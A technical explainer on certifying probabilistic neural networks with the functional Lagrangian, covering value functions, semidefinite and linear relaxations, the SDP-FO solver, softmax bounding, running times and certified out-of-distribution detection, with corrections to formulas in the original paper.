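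With these functions the objective of the output problem is $c(x) - c(x)$, which is zero everywhere. The objective of each middle problem is $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k(x)}[\lambda_{k+1}^*(y)] - \lambda_k^*(x)$, which is zero by definition. Only the input problem remains:

$$g(\lambda^*) = \max_{p_0 \in \mathcal{P}_0} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(x)}[\lambda_1^*(y)]$$

Here $\lambda_1^*$ is an average of $\lambda_2^*$ over the randomness of the next layer, $\lambda_2^*$ is an average of $\lambda_3^*$, and so on until $c$. Because the layers' random draws are independent, these nested averages equal the average of $c$ over the network's output distribution. The right-hand side is therefore the maximum of $\psi(\phi(p_0))$, which is OPT.

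The number $\lambda_k^*(x)$ is the expected final score of a network whose activations at layer $k$ are $x$. This is the value function of dynamic programming, which solves multi-stage problems by starting from the last stage. The recursion contains averages but no maximum because the adversary makes only one choice, the input distribution, and everything afterwards is random.

This reading explains the results for the two toy networks from the previous section. In the network that computes $h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$, the value function at the hidden layer is linear, so linear multipliers gave the exact answer. In the network that copies its input, the value function is $|z_1 - z_2|$, which no linear function approximates well.

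Multipliers that only approximate the value functions still give good bounds. Suppose that each $\lambda_k$ differs from $\lambda_k^*$ by at most $\delta_k$ anywhere in its box. The output problem is then at most $\delta_K$, each middle problem at most $\delta_k + \delta_{k+1}$, and the input problem at most $\text{OPT} + \delta_1$. Adding these up gives

$$\text{OPT} \le g(\lambda) \le \text{OPT} + 2 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k$$

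For a network with four layers and errors of at most 0.01, the bound is at most 0.08 too high. BNN-DP, a later method for Bayesian networks, approximates the same value functions.

### Why the problem stays hard

The optimal multipliers move all of the difficulty into the input problem. In a deterministic network, $\lambda_1^*$ is the rest of the network followed by $c$. Evaluating it at one point takes a single forward pass, but maximising it over all permitted images is the original verification problem. Dvijotham et al. (2018) proved that this problem is NP-hard, so computing $g(\lambda^*)$ in polynomial time for every network would imply P = NP. The theorem shows that an exact certificate exists but gives no efficient way to compute it.

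Stochastic networks add a further obstacle, because even one value of $\lambda_k^*$ can be infeasible to compute exactly. In the CIFAR classifiers that apply dropout to 128 neurons, the value function just before the dropout is an average over $2^{128}$ masks, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Sampling masks gives an estimate, but a guarantee based on it would hold only with some probability, and Berrada and colleagues left that to future work.

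The paper uses multipliers whose averages over the random weights have exact formulas. For a layer $W s(x) + b$ with independent random weights, these include linear, quadratic and exponential functions. The average of a quadratic depends only on the means and variances of the weights. The average of an exponential is a product with one factor per weight, and each factor has a simple form for Gaussian weights and for dropout. More flexible multipliers can come closer to the value function, but they make the inner problems harder to solve.

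### Specifications that are not averages

The exactness proof requires $\psi$ to be an average, and the bound can fail to be exact otherwise. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and let $\mathcal{P}_0$ consist of two distributions, one that always yields −1 and one that always yields 1. Let $\psi$ be the variance of the output. The output is constant under each distribution, so its variance is 0 and OPT is 0.

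If the output problem ranges over all distributions on the interval from −1 to 1, the dual bound is

$$g(\lambda) = \max_{p} \left( \text{Var}(p) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\lambda(x)] \right) + \max\left( \lambda(-1), \lambda(1) \right)$$

The distribution that yields −1 or 1 with equal probability has variance 1. The average of $\lambda$ under it is at most the larger of $\lambda(-1)$ and $\lambda(1)$, so $g(\lambda)$ is at least 1 for every function $\lambda$. The choice $\lambda = 0$ attains this value, since no distribution on the interval has a variance above 1. The best bound over all functional multipliers is therefore 1.

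The penalties cause this gap because they are averages, so they cannot rule out a mixture of two permitted inputs. Mixtures create no gap when $\psi$ is also an average, because $\psi$ is never higher for a mixture than for its best component. But the variance of a mixture can exceed the variance of every component.

In this example a verifier can avoid the gap by certifying the two inputs separately. For the input 1, the multiplier $\lambda(x) = (x-1)^2$ turns the objective of the output problem into $-(\mathbb{E}[x] - 1)^2$, which is at most 0. Since $\lambda(1)$ is also 0, the bound is exact. If the input can lie anywhere in an interval, a verifier can split it into pieces of width $w$ and obtain a bound of $w^2/4$, or 0.0025 for pieces of width 0.1. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the input dimension, so this takes a lot of computation when there are many dimensions.

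The gap does not affect the specifications that Berrada and colleagues tested, which are all averages.

### Older work on nonlinear penalties

Ordinary Lagrange multipliers usually leave a duality gap in nonconvex problems, and optimisation theorists were looking for ways to close it long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. A common approach is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a nonlinear function of the constraint violation to the linear penalty. *A geometric framework for nonconvex optimization duality using augmented lagrangian functions* (Nedich and Ozdaglar) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for the gap to vanish. Feizollahi, Ahmed and Sun studied exact duals of this type for linear programs in which some variables must be integers.

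Berrada and colleagues cite both works, but describe such ideas as a theoretical construct that had not led to practical algorithms for problems with the layered structure of a network. Practical algorithms do exist for other problems. *Revisiting Augmented Lagrangian Duals* (2020) proposes one for nonconvex problems, including those with integer variables, that closes the duality gap even if it solves the subproblems inexactly.

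The layered structure is also where the two approaches differ. An augmented Lagrangian might penalise the squared mismatch between two layers:

$$\|x_{k+1} - h_k(x_k)\|^2 = \|x_{k+1}\|^2 - 2\, x_{k+1}^T h_k(x_k) + \|h_k(x_k)\|^2$$

The middle term multiplies the activations of one layer by those of the next, so a verifier can no longer maximise over each layer separately. The functional penalty $\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) - \lambda_{k+1}(h_k(x_k))$ has no such term and always splits by layer, but a fixed penalty shape no longer suffices, so the verifier has to search for a good function at every layer.

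### Linear multipliers and the linear-programming barrier

With linear multipliers the framework reduces to the 2018 dual of Dvijotham and colleagues. Berrada and colleagues show this for a deterministic network whose layers alternate between a linear map $Wx + b$ and an activation function $s$ that acts on each neuron separately. If $\lambda_k(x) = \theta_k^T x$, the inner problem of a linear layer has the solution

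$$\max_{l \le x \le u} \left[ \theta_{k+1}^T (Wx + b) - \theta_k^T x \right] = \theta_{k+1}^T b + \sum_i \max(r_i l_i,\, r_i u_i), \qquad r = W^T \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the activation bounds. This matches the calculation in the 2018 paper, and so does the neuron-by-neuron maximisation for an activation layer.

Dvijotham and colleagues had already shown that, for ReLU networks, their dual is equivalent to the dual of a linear program that Ehlers published in 2017. The program keeps the linear layers as they are and loosens each ReLU. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $y$ may be any number that satisfies

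$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

These three inequalities describe a triangle. For $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the triangle allows an output of 1 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0.

On the copying network, the linear program and the best linear multipliers both give a bound of 2. The network's output $|z_1 - z_2|$ is the sum of $\text{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1)$, and bound propagation gives limits of −2 and 2 for both differences. The linear program enforces $z_1 = z_2$, so both differences are 0, but its relaxation still allows each ReLU to output 1. Better activation bounds would make the result exact here, because with limits of 0 and 0 both triangles shrink to a point.

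The 2018 dual is derived from the original nonconvex problem, but for ReLU, sigmoid and most other common activation functions it gives exactly the same bound as the best convex relaxation that treats each layer separately. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* and spent more than 22 CPU-years measuring how much the limit matters. On ReLU networks, solving the relaxation to optimality certified only slightly larger perturbations than an approximate method that needs less compute. The smallest perturbations with which an attack succeeded were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified ones.

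The functional Lagrangian is subject to the same barrier if it uses linear multipliers and the same fine division into layers. Random weights do not change this, because only their averages affect the middle layers. In the experiments on random networks, any advantage over worst-case methods comes from this averaging and from how the method handles the output softmax, not from a tighter relaxation of the ReLUs.

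### Quadratic multipliers and semidefinite programming

Quadratic multipliers can pass the barrier, and they also connect the method to an earlier one. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes $y = \text{ReLU}(z)$ exactly by the conditions $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y - z) = 0$. The last condition contains products of activations. The paper collects all such products in a matrix $P$, along with the activations themselves.

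For an actual run of the network, each entry of $P$ is the product of two activations. The relaxation requires only that $P$ be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of activations, as computed from $P$, is never negative. The entries of such a matrix can be viewed as averages of activations and of their products under some distribution. Optimising over these matrices is a convex problem called semidefinite programming (SDP).

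In the copying network the products $z_1^2$, $z_1 z_2$ and $z_2^2$ are all equal, so the average of $(z_1 - z_2)^2$ is 0. Together with the condition $y^2 = y(z_1 - z_2)$, this forces the output of the first ReLU to be 0, and the second ReLU's output is 0 for the same reason. The bound is therefore 0, which is exact, even though the limits on the differences are still −2 and 2.

Berrada and colleagues proved that quadratic multipliers give the same optimal bound as this semidefinite program if the verifier also uses semidefinite relaxations for the inner problems. The argument has three steps:

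- The original program has one large matrix for the whole network, but its objective and constraints involve only products within a layer or between adjacent layers. One can therefore use a smaller matrix for each pair of adjacent layers. A theorem on completing matrices guarantees that a large positive semidefinite matrix exists whenever the small ones agree where they overlap.
- Two neighbouring matrices overlap in the layer they share. They must agree on the averages of its activations, $P[x]$, and on the averages of their products, $P[xx^T]$.
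- A Lagrangian relaxation of these conditions attaches a vector $q$ to the averages and a matrix $Q$ to the products. The resulting penalty is the average of $q^T x + \frac{1}{2} x^T Q x$, a quadratic functional multiplier.

Since the semidefinite program is convex, its dual has the same optimal value. The equivalence depends on relaxing the inner problems. Solving them exactly could give a tighter bound with the same multipliers, but maximising a general quadratic function over a box is NP-hard.

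### The SDP-FO solver

Raghunathan and colleagues solved their program with an off-the-shelf interior-point solver, which limited them to small networks. The memory use of such solvers grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons, reaching about 10 petabytes for 10,000 activations. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) introduced SDP-FO, which solves the same relaxation with memory that grows only linearly with the number of activations. Several of SDP-FO's developers later worked on the functional Lagrangian.

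SDP-FO works with the dual problem. After rescaling, every activation lies between −1 and 1, and for given multipliers the relaxed objective is a quadratic function $c + g^T x + \frac{1}{2} x^T H x$. The solver has to bound its maximum. It combines $g$ and $H$ into one matrix and looks for nonnegative numbers $\kappa_i$, one for each activation and one extra:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & g^T \\ g & H \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{diag}(\kappa) - M \text{ positive semidefinite} \;\Rightarrow\; \max_x \left[ c + g^T x + \tfrac{1}{2} x^T H x \right] \le c + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \kappa_i$$

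If $\kappa$ fails the condition, adding the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue of $\text{diag}(\kappa) - M$ to every entry of $\kappa$ makes the condition hold. Every $\kappa$ therefore leads to a valid bound.

For example, the function $x_1 x_2$ has a maximum of 1. With $\kappa = (0, 1, 1)$, the matrix is positive semidefinite and the bound is exactly 1. With $\kappa = (0, 0, 0)$, the smallest eigenvalue is −1, so the repair adds 1 to each entry of $\kappa$ and the bound is 1.5.

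The solver never stores $M$ because it needs only products of $M$ with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. During the search, the solver estimates the smallest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which takes 0.2 seconds per step on a large convolutional network. An estimate that is too high could produce a false certificate, so the final bound uses an exact eigenvalue computation, which takes five minutes.

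Dathathri and colleagues tested SDP-FO on verification-agnostic networks, which were not trained to be easy to verify. The table shows four of these networks, trained on images altered by an attack, from MNIST (digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Verified accuracy is the share of 500 test images for which the method proves that the network predicts the correct label under every perturbation up to $\epsilon$. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the verified accuracy of any sound method.

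| Network | $\epsilon$ | Accuracy under attack | SDP-FO | Interior-point SDP | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, about 1,000 activations | 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 82% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional, about 10,000 activations | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | not reported | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, about 10,000 activations | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | out of memory | 5.8% |
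| CIFAR-10, convolutional, about 20,000 activations | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | out of memory | 2.2% |

The interior-point figures come from Raghunathan and colleagues. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the difference between 82% and 91.0% in the first row to tighter activation bounds, which they computed by propagating linear functions rather than intervals through the network. Both solvers address the same relaxation, so a better formulation does not explain the difference.

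The last row shows a limit of the method. The larger CIFAR network is more accurate under attack than the smaller one, but SDP-FO certifies fewer images for it, and in preliminary tests the gap grew further with network size.

SDP-FO also produced DeepMind's earlier certificates for VAE reconstructions. For about half of the test images, it certified all codes within 0.5 standard deviations of the mean, while interval propagation reached only 0.01 standard deviations.

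### A comparison of multipliers on one network

In the February 2021 version of their paper, Berrada and colleagues included an experiment that isolates the choice of multiplier, but they left it out of the NeurIPS version. It uses the adversarially trained MNIST network of Raghunathan and colleagues from the table's first row, which is fully connected, with three hidden layers and no randomness. The experiment counts how many of the first 100 test images each type of multiplier could prove robust at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

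Linear multipliers certified 72 images, small neural-network multipliers with up to 20 hidden ReLUs certified 76 and 77, and quadratic multipliers certified 79. More flexible multipliers therefore certified more images, but the specialised solver, SDP-FO, certified 88, more than any of them.

The neural-network multipliers were hard to use because their inner maximization problems resemble small verification problems. While searching for good multipliers, Berrada and colleagues only approximated the maxima, using an attack with 300 random restarts followed by gradient ascent. For the final certificate, they used SCIP, an integer programming solver that gives a guaranteed bound. Each hidden ReLU in a multiplier adds a binary variable, and SCIP reached its time limit on some runs.

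When a run did not finish, they set its bound to infinity and used the best bound from a simpler multiplier instead. Their formula for this has a maximum, but the procedure only makes sense with a minimum. A more complex network multiplier can therefore never score worse than a simpler one, and the rise from 72 to 77 is partly due to this rule.

As a check, the paper compares the bounds without the fallback on 50 problems for which SCIP finished. Most bounds improved with the more flexible multipliers, but a few became slightly worse because the search had found poor ones.

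The gap between 79 and 88 probably has little to do with quadratic functions themselves, because by the equivalence result, quadratic multipliers and SDP-FO have the same optimal bound if they use the same activation bounds. The missing images must then be due to an incomplete search or different activation bounds. The search already took 150,000 steps for the quadratic multipliers, compared with 6,000 for the linear part of the network multipliers and a similar number for the rest. SDP-FO took at most about 15 minutes per problem on one GPU for networks of this size, while the interior-point solver needed 25 minutes on a four-core CPU.

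The result for linear multipliers is also much better than the 26.6% that Dathathri and colleagues reported for the linear program on the same network. Different activation bounds could explain this. The division into layers could too, because Berrada and colleagues grouped each linear map with the ReLUs that follow it. An exact maximum over such a group accounts for the dependencies between its neurons, so even linear multipliers can pass the barrier that Salman and colleagues described.

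## How is a certificate computed, and what limits its scale?

Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, but the MNIST comparison suggested that a weak search leaves robust images uncertified. Berrada and colleagues search by gradient descent (Algorithm 1 in their paper). The verifier first computes activation bounds for every layer, then lowers the dual bound step by step, and evaluates it once more for the final multipliers.

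### Algorithm 1

The search needs multipliers of a fixed shape with adjustable coefficients $\theta$. A linear multiplier has one coefficient per neuron, and a quadratic one also has a coefficient for every pair of neurons. The aim is to find

$$\min_\theta \sum_{k=0}^{K} \max_{x_k} g_k(x_k; \theta)$$

where $g_k$ is the objective of the inner problem for layer $k$. At each step the algorithm solves the inner problems, which can run in parallel, computes the gradient of each maximum with respect to $\theta$, adds the gradients up and moves $\theta$ a small distance in the opposite direction.

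For linear multipliers the gradient has a simple meaning. Let $x_k^*$ be the activations that solve the inner problem of layer $k$. Then

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta_{k+1}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k(x_k^*)}[y] - x_{k+1}^*$$

This is the gap between layer $k$'s average output and the input used in the next inner problem. Each step changes the penalty rates so that this mismatch raises the objective less.

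For the toy network with output $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) - 1.5$, the search starts with both multipliers at 0, uses a step size of 0.5, and breaks ties between equally good solutions in favour of the upper limit. The multipliers move from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), and the bound goes from 0.5 to 0.5 to 0. The specification requires an output of at most 0, so the search can stop after these two steps. Two more steps lead to (1, 1) and the exact bound of −0.5.

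Only the final evaluation has to be rigorous, meaning it must compute each maximum exactly or overestimate it. An inaccurate solution during the search gives a wrong gradient and perhaps worse multipliers, but a rigorous evaluation of those multipliers still gives a valid dual bound. Stopping early also requires a rigorous evaluation, because a rough estimate below zero does not prove that the specification holds.

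The algorithm can therefore use quick methods for the search and slow ones for the certificate:

| Inner problem | Method during the search | Method for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, linear multipliers | exact formula | same formula |
| Middle layer, quadratic multipliers | semidefinite upper bound | same bound |
| Middle layer, small neural networks as multipliers | attack and gradient ascent | integer programming |
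| Output layer with a softmax | gradient ascent from two starting points | enumeration of all cases |

### The formula for linear multipliers

Suppose a layer computes $W s(x) + b$, where $s$ acts on each neuron separately and the weights $W$ and biases $b$ are random. The average of a linear function is the linear function of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\theta_{k+1}^T (W s(x) + b)\right] - \theta_k^T x = \theta_{k+1}^T \mathbb{E}[b] + \sum_i \left( a_i\, s(x_i) - \theta_{k,i}\, x_i \right), \qquad a = \mathbb{E}[W]^T \theta_{k+1}$$

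Each term of the sum contains only one neuron, so the verifier can maximise each term separately between the neuron's limits $l_i$ and $u_i$. If $s$ is the ReLU, the term is linear on either side of zero, so its maximum is at $l_i$, at $u_i$ or, if the limits have opposite signs, possibly at 0. The verifier evaluates the term at these two or three points and keeps the largest value.

This formula depends only on the average weights, so one can run the algorithm for deterministic networks on a network with those weights. Symmetric truncation doesn't change a Gaussian's mean, so the truncated and untruncated posteriors give the same formula. The rest of the randomness affects the certificate through the activation bounds, which must hold for every possible draw.

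Those bounds have a large effect. Suppose a neuron has limits −2 and 3 and a coefficient $a_i = 1$. If nothing else constrained $\theta_{k,i}$, the best choice would be 0.6, and the term's maximum would be 1.2. With limits of −20 and 30, the best choice would still be 0.6, but the maximum would be 12. Limits ten times as wide add ten times as much slack, which no linear multiplier can remove.

Random weights make loose bounds hard to avoid. The weights in an ordinary layer are known constants, but in a random layer both the weight and the activation can lie anywhere in an interval, so the verifier must allow for the worst-case product of the two. Suppose a layer has 128 inputs between 0 and 1, and its weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, cut off at three standard deviations. Interval arithmetic then bounds each output between −38.4 and 38.4, although the standard deviation of an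 output is at most 1.13. After a ReLU and another such layer, the bounds are about ±1,475, while typical values are still around 1.

### Averages of quadratic and exponential terms

More flexible multipliers can use the spread of the weights as well as their means. Write $u = s(x)$ for the values that enter the random layer, and let weight $W_{ij}$ have mean $\mu_{ij}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ij}$. A bias counts as a weight on a neuron whose value is always 1. For independent Gaussian weights, output $i$ has mean $m_i = \sum_j \mu_{ij} u_j$ and variance $v_i = \sum_j \sigma_{ij}^2 u_j^2$, and

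$$\mathbb{E}\left[q^T y + \tfrac{1}{2} y^T Q y\right] = q^T m + \tfrac{1}{2} m^T Q m + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i Q_{ii} v_i$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\gamma^T y}\right] = \prod_{i,j} \exp\left( \gamma_i \mu_{ij} u_j + \tfrac{1}{2} \gamma_i^2 \sigma_{ij}^2 u_j^2 \right)$$

Berrada and colleagues print the variance with $u_j$ instead of $u_j^2$. For a weight with standard deviation 0.1 and an activation of 10, the correct contribution to the variance is 1, but the printed formula gives 0.1. Their dropout formula also omits the square on the weight, so a negative weight would contribute a negative variance. They also mislabel the probability of keeping a neuron as the probability of dropout.

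Dropout needs another correction. The paper's formulas assume that each weight drops out independently, but standard dropout switches off a whole neuron and with it all of its outgoing weights. Suppose a neuron with value 1 feeds two outputs through weights of 1 and stays on half the time. The outputs are always equal, so the average of $-(y_1 - y_2)^2$ is 0. With independent weights the same average would be −0.5, and a verifier that used this number could issue a false certificate. For neurons that stay on with probability $p$, leaving out the bias, the correct formulas are

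$$m_i = p \sum_j \mu_{ij} u_j, \qquad \text{Cov}(y_i, y_k) = p(1-p) \sum_j \mu_{ij}\, \mu_{kj}\, u_j^2$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\gamma^T y}\right] = \prod_j \left( 1 - p + p \exp\left( u_j \sum_i \gamma_i \mu_{ij} \right) \right)$$

The sum over outputs inside the exponential accounts for the shared mask.

None of these slips affects the published results. Every experiment on networks with random weights or dropout used linear multipliers, for which only the means matter. Quadratic multipliers were used only in the deterministic MNIST comparison, and exponential ones only for noisy inputs to deterministic networks. The experiments therefore did not test the framework's ability to use the variance of the weights on a real Bayesian network, though this ability lowered the bound from 0.67 to 0.006 in the example with 100 weights.

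### The softmax problem

The output layer is the hardest part of the final evaluation. With linear multipliers, the verifier has to maximise

$$f(x) = \sum_i \mu_i\, \text{softmax}(x)_i - \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$$

over all logits between their limits. Here $\mu$ encodes the specification. For the confidence in one label, $\mu$ is 1 for that label and 0 for the others. This function can have several local maxima.

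In an example with two labels, the logit of the label in question is fixed at 0, the rival's logit $z$ lies between −2 and 2, and the multiplier is $-0.2z$. The function to maximize is then $1/(1+e^z) + 0.2z$. It rises from 0.481 at $z = -2$ to 0.531 at $z = -0.96$, falls, and then rises again to 0.519 at $z = 2$. Gradient ascent that starts at the right end stays there and returns 0.519 instead of the maximum, 0.531.

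During the search, Berrada and colleagues run gradient ascent from two starting points and keep the better result. One point maximizes the objective without the linear term, and the other maximizes it without the softmax. In the example these are $z = -2$ and $z = 2$, so the method finds the true maximum. Two starting points do not guarantee this in general, so the certificate needs a stronger method.

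At the maximum, every logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or somewhere in between. With $d$ labels this makes $3^d$ cases, and the exact method goes through all of them. In each case the logits at their limits are known. For every other logit the derivative of $f$ must be zero, which gives

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\mu_i - \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \sum_j \mu_j\, p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax value of label $i$. All the unknown probabilities depend on the single number $\kappa$. Substituting them into the definition of $\kappa$ leaves one equation:

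$$\kappa - r = \sum_{i \text{ free}} \frac{(\mu_i - r)\, \lambda_i}{\mu_i - \kappa}$$

Here $r$ is the average of $\mu$ over the logits at their limits, weighted by the exponentials of those logits. Multiplying out the denominators turns this into a polynomial equation with at most $d + 1$ solutions. The verifier converts each solution back into logits, discards any solution whose logits violate the limits, and keeps the largest value of $f$ over all cases.

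The paper prints $\mu_i(1 - r)$ where the derivation gives $\mu_i - r$. For the confidence in one label, the two versions agree when that label's logit is free, but not when it sits at a limit. In the two-label example, the printed equation places the inner candidate at $z = -1.39$, and the enumeration then returns 0.523 instead of 0.531, which is too low and could produce a false certificate. The experiments on random networks use this enumeration for their final bounds, so the soundness of those bounds depends on whether the code uses the correct equation.

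With ten labels there are 59,049 cases, so bounding the confidence in every label takes 590,490, which a computer can handle easily. With the 1,000 labels of a large image classifier there would be about $10^{477}$ cases, too many to enumerate.

The February 2021 version of the paper also contains a method whose cost does not grow exponentially with the number of labels. It applies to the confidence $c(x)$ in a single label $t$. The verifier divides the range of possible confidences with a grid $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_N$ and computes, for each interval,

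$$M_i = \max_x \left[ -\lambda^T x \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \sum_j \exp(x_j - x_t) \le 1$$

The constraint that the confidence is at least $t_i$ is convex and the objective is linear, so standard solvers find the global maximum. Any permitted $x$ has a confidence between some $t_i$ and $t_{i+1}$, so $f(x)$ is at most $M_i + t_{i+1}$. The largest of these sums is therefore a valid upper bound. It exceeds the true maximum by at most the width of the widest interval, because the point that attains $M_i$ has a confidence of at least $t_i$. With 100 intervals of width 0.01, the verifier solves 100 convex problems per label, however many labels the network has, and the bound exceeds the true maximum by at most 0.01.

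### Network sizes and running times

The largest random networks that Berrada and colleagues verified are CIFAR classifiers with four convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 128 neurons with dropout, and an output layer. The widest has about 0.5 million parameters, compared with 138 million for the largest image classifier in the 2026 verification competition. Their results table lists 3.0 to 11.8 million neurons for the three widest networks. These counts are 128 times too high, since the architecture they describe has about 23,000 to 92,000 neurons. The table also understates the size of the MNIST Bayesian network, listing 2,000 parameters when the first layer alone has 100,352 weights.

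The table below gives the median time to bound the network's confidence on one unfamiliar image, measured over 500 images on one or two processor cores. These runs used simple interval arithmetic for the random layers. The ranges for the MNIST networks cover three perturbation sizes.

| Network | Activation bounds | Additional time for the multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Bayesian, two hidden layers of 128 | 1.1–1.3 s | 13–18 s |
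| MNIST, convolutional with dropout | 50–79 s | 13–25 s |
| CIFAR, dropout, 16 filters in the first layer | 426 s | 21 s |
| CIFAR, dropout, 32 filters | 1,035 s | 21 s |
| CIFAR, dropout, 64 filters | 8,550 s | 42 s |

Certifying the widest network takes 2.4 hours. Most of that time goes into computing activation bounds, and less than 1% goes into the functional Lagrangian. Quadrupling the number of filters made the bound computation 20 times slower. The bounds limit both how tight a certificate can be and how quickly it can be computed. Any faster method for computing good bounds would also speed up certification with the functional Lagrangian.

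For robust classification, by contrast, the search for multipliers took most of the time. On small Bayesian networks with 128 to 1,024 hidden neurons, the search took six to seven minutes on a GPU, while activation bounds took less than two seconds. The objective contains the difference between two softmax values, and the search maximised it with the same kind of attack used for the neural-network multipliers in the MNIST comparison. The search also ran for 3,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for the confidence bounds.

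More flexible multipliers increase the running time much further. In the deterministic MNIST comparison, verification took about seven hours on average with linear multipliers, 12 hours with quadratic ones and 34 hours with small neural networks with 20 hidden ReLUs, while SDP-FO took minutes. Even the linear multipliers were slow there because Berrada and colleagues had grouped the layers in a way that required integer programming. On deterministic convolutional networks with the simpler grouping, where the closed formula applies, 100,000 steps took less than six minutes on average.

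Memory also limits quadratic multipliers. The first layer of the widest CIFAR network has 65,536 neurons, so a full matrix $Q$ for it would contain 4.3 billion numbers, compared with 65,536 for a linear multiplier.

### The software

The open-source library *jax_verify* includes the functional Lagrangian. It is written for JAX, a Python system for numerical computing that can automatically transform programs, for instance to compute their gradients. The library also contains SDP-FO, interval bound propagation, several methods that propagate linear functions, the triangle relaxation and an integer programming method, so users can try the baseline and the framework on the same network.

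Most of the library's methods take a network, written as an ordinary JAX function, along with bounds on its inputs, and return bounds on its outputs. For a probabilistic specification, the user must also describe the distribution of the weights and the quantity to bound. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

### Language models

Language models are thousands of times larger than these classifiers, and they generate text by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feeding it back as input. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) write in *BEAVER* that verifiers for Bayesian networks, such as the functional Lagrangian, cannot handle this. Their method fixes a single prompt and explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the most probable. It adds up the probability of the responses that satisfy a property and of those that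 violate it, and counts the unexplored remainder as unknown, which gives sound lower and upper bounds. They applied it to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and responses of at most 32 tokens, which took about two minutes per prompt. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given toxic prompts with adversarial instructions, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic response averaged 0.022 and 0.237. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove only lower bounds on the probability of a harmful response, so their method can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. Both methods scale because they run the model on specific inputs and need no activation bounds. However, a proof for one prompt does not extend to a reworded one, whereas a functional Lagrangian certificate covers every input in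 a set.

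## What could be certified about low confidence on unfamiliar inputs?

For each OOD image, the method computes a proved upper limit on the network's confidence under every permitted perturbation. A limit of 0.3 helps distinguish unfamiliar images if the network is usually 0.9 confident on familiar ones, but not if it is often only 0.25 confident on them. Berrada and colleagues therefore judged the limits by how well they separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They compared handwritten letters with digits, and small photographs of new classes with photographs of the classes a network had learned.

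### Guaranteed and adversarial AUC

A confidence-based detector rejects an input when the network's confidence falls below a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates familiar inputs from OOD ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input. Perfect separation gives 100%, and random scores give 50% on average.

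An attacker who raises the confidence on OOD images lowers the AUC. To measure this, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, use the worst-case AUC:

$$\text{worst-case AUC} = \mathbb{P}_{x,z}\left( h(x) > \max_{\|z' - z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} h(z') \right)$$

Here $h$ is the confidence, $x$ a familiar input, $z$ an OOD input, and $\epsilon$ the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. The attacker can perturb every OOD image but none of the familiar ones.

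The maximum confidence is usually too hard to compute, so researchers use upper and lower bounds on it instead. A proven upper bound gives the guaranteed AUC, which is never higher than the worst-case AUC. The highest confidence that an attack reached is a lower bound, and it gives the adversarial AUC, which is never lower than the worst-case AUC.

Suppose a network's confidence is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 on three familiar inputs, and a verifier proves that its confidence on two OOD inputs cannot exceed 0.55 and 0.97. The AUC is the fraction of the six pairs of familiar and OOD inputs in which the familiar input has the higher confidence. All three familiar confidences exceed 0.55 and none exceeds 0.97, so the guaranteed AUC is 3/6, or 50%. If the best attack found raises the OOD confidences to only 0.40 and 0.80, the familiar input has the higher confidence in five pairs, and the adversarial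 AUC is 5/6, or 83%. The worst-case AUC lies between 50% and 83%.

A guaranteed AUC of 0 means that no familiar input has a confidence above any of the proved limits, usually because the limits are all close to 1. The detector may still work. For example, if a verifier can only prove that each of ten logits lies between −5 and 5, it must allow for one logit at 5 and nine at −5. That gives a confidence of 0.9996, even if the network's confidence on the image never exceeds 0.2. Methods without a proof have a guaranteed AUC of 0 by definition.

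A guaranteed AUC below 50% can show that one verifier is better than another, but it does not prove that confidence is a useful warning signal under attack. A detector that ignored the image and returned a random score would average 50% under any perturbation.

### Results for random networks

Two of the networks classify MNIST digits. One is a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and truncated weights. The other is LeNet, a small convolutional network, with a dropout rate of 0.5 in its last fully connected layer. Berrada and colleagues left out LeNet's max-pooling layers to simplify bound propagation. The unfamiliar inputs were 500 handwritten letters from EMNIST, and the multipliers were linear.

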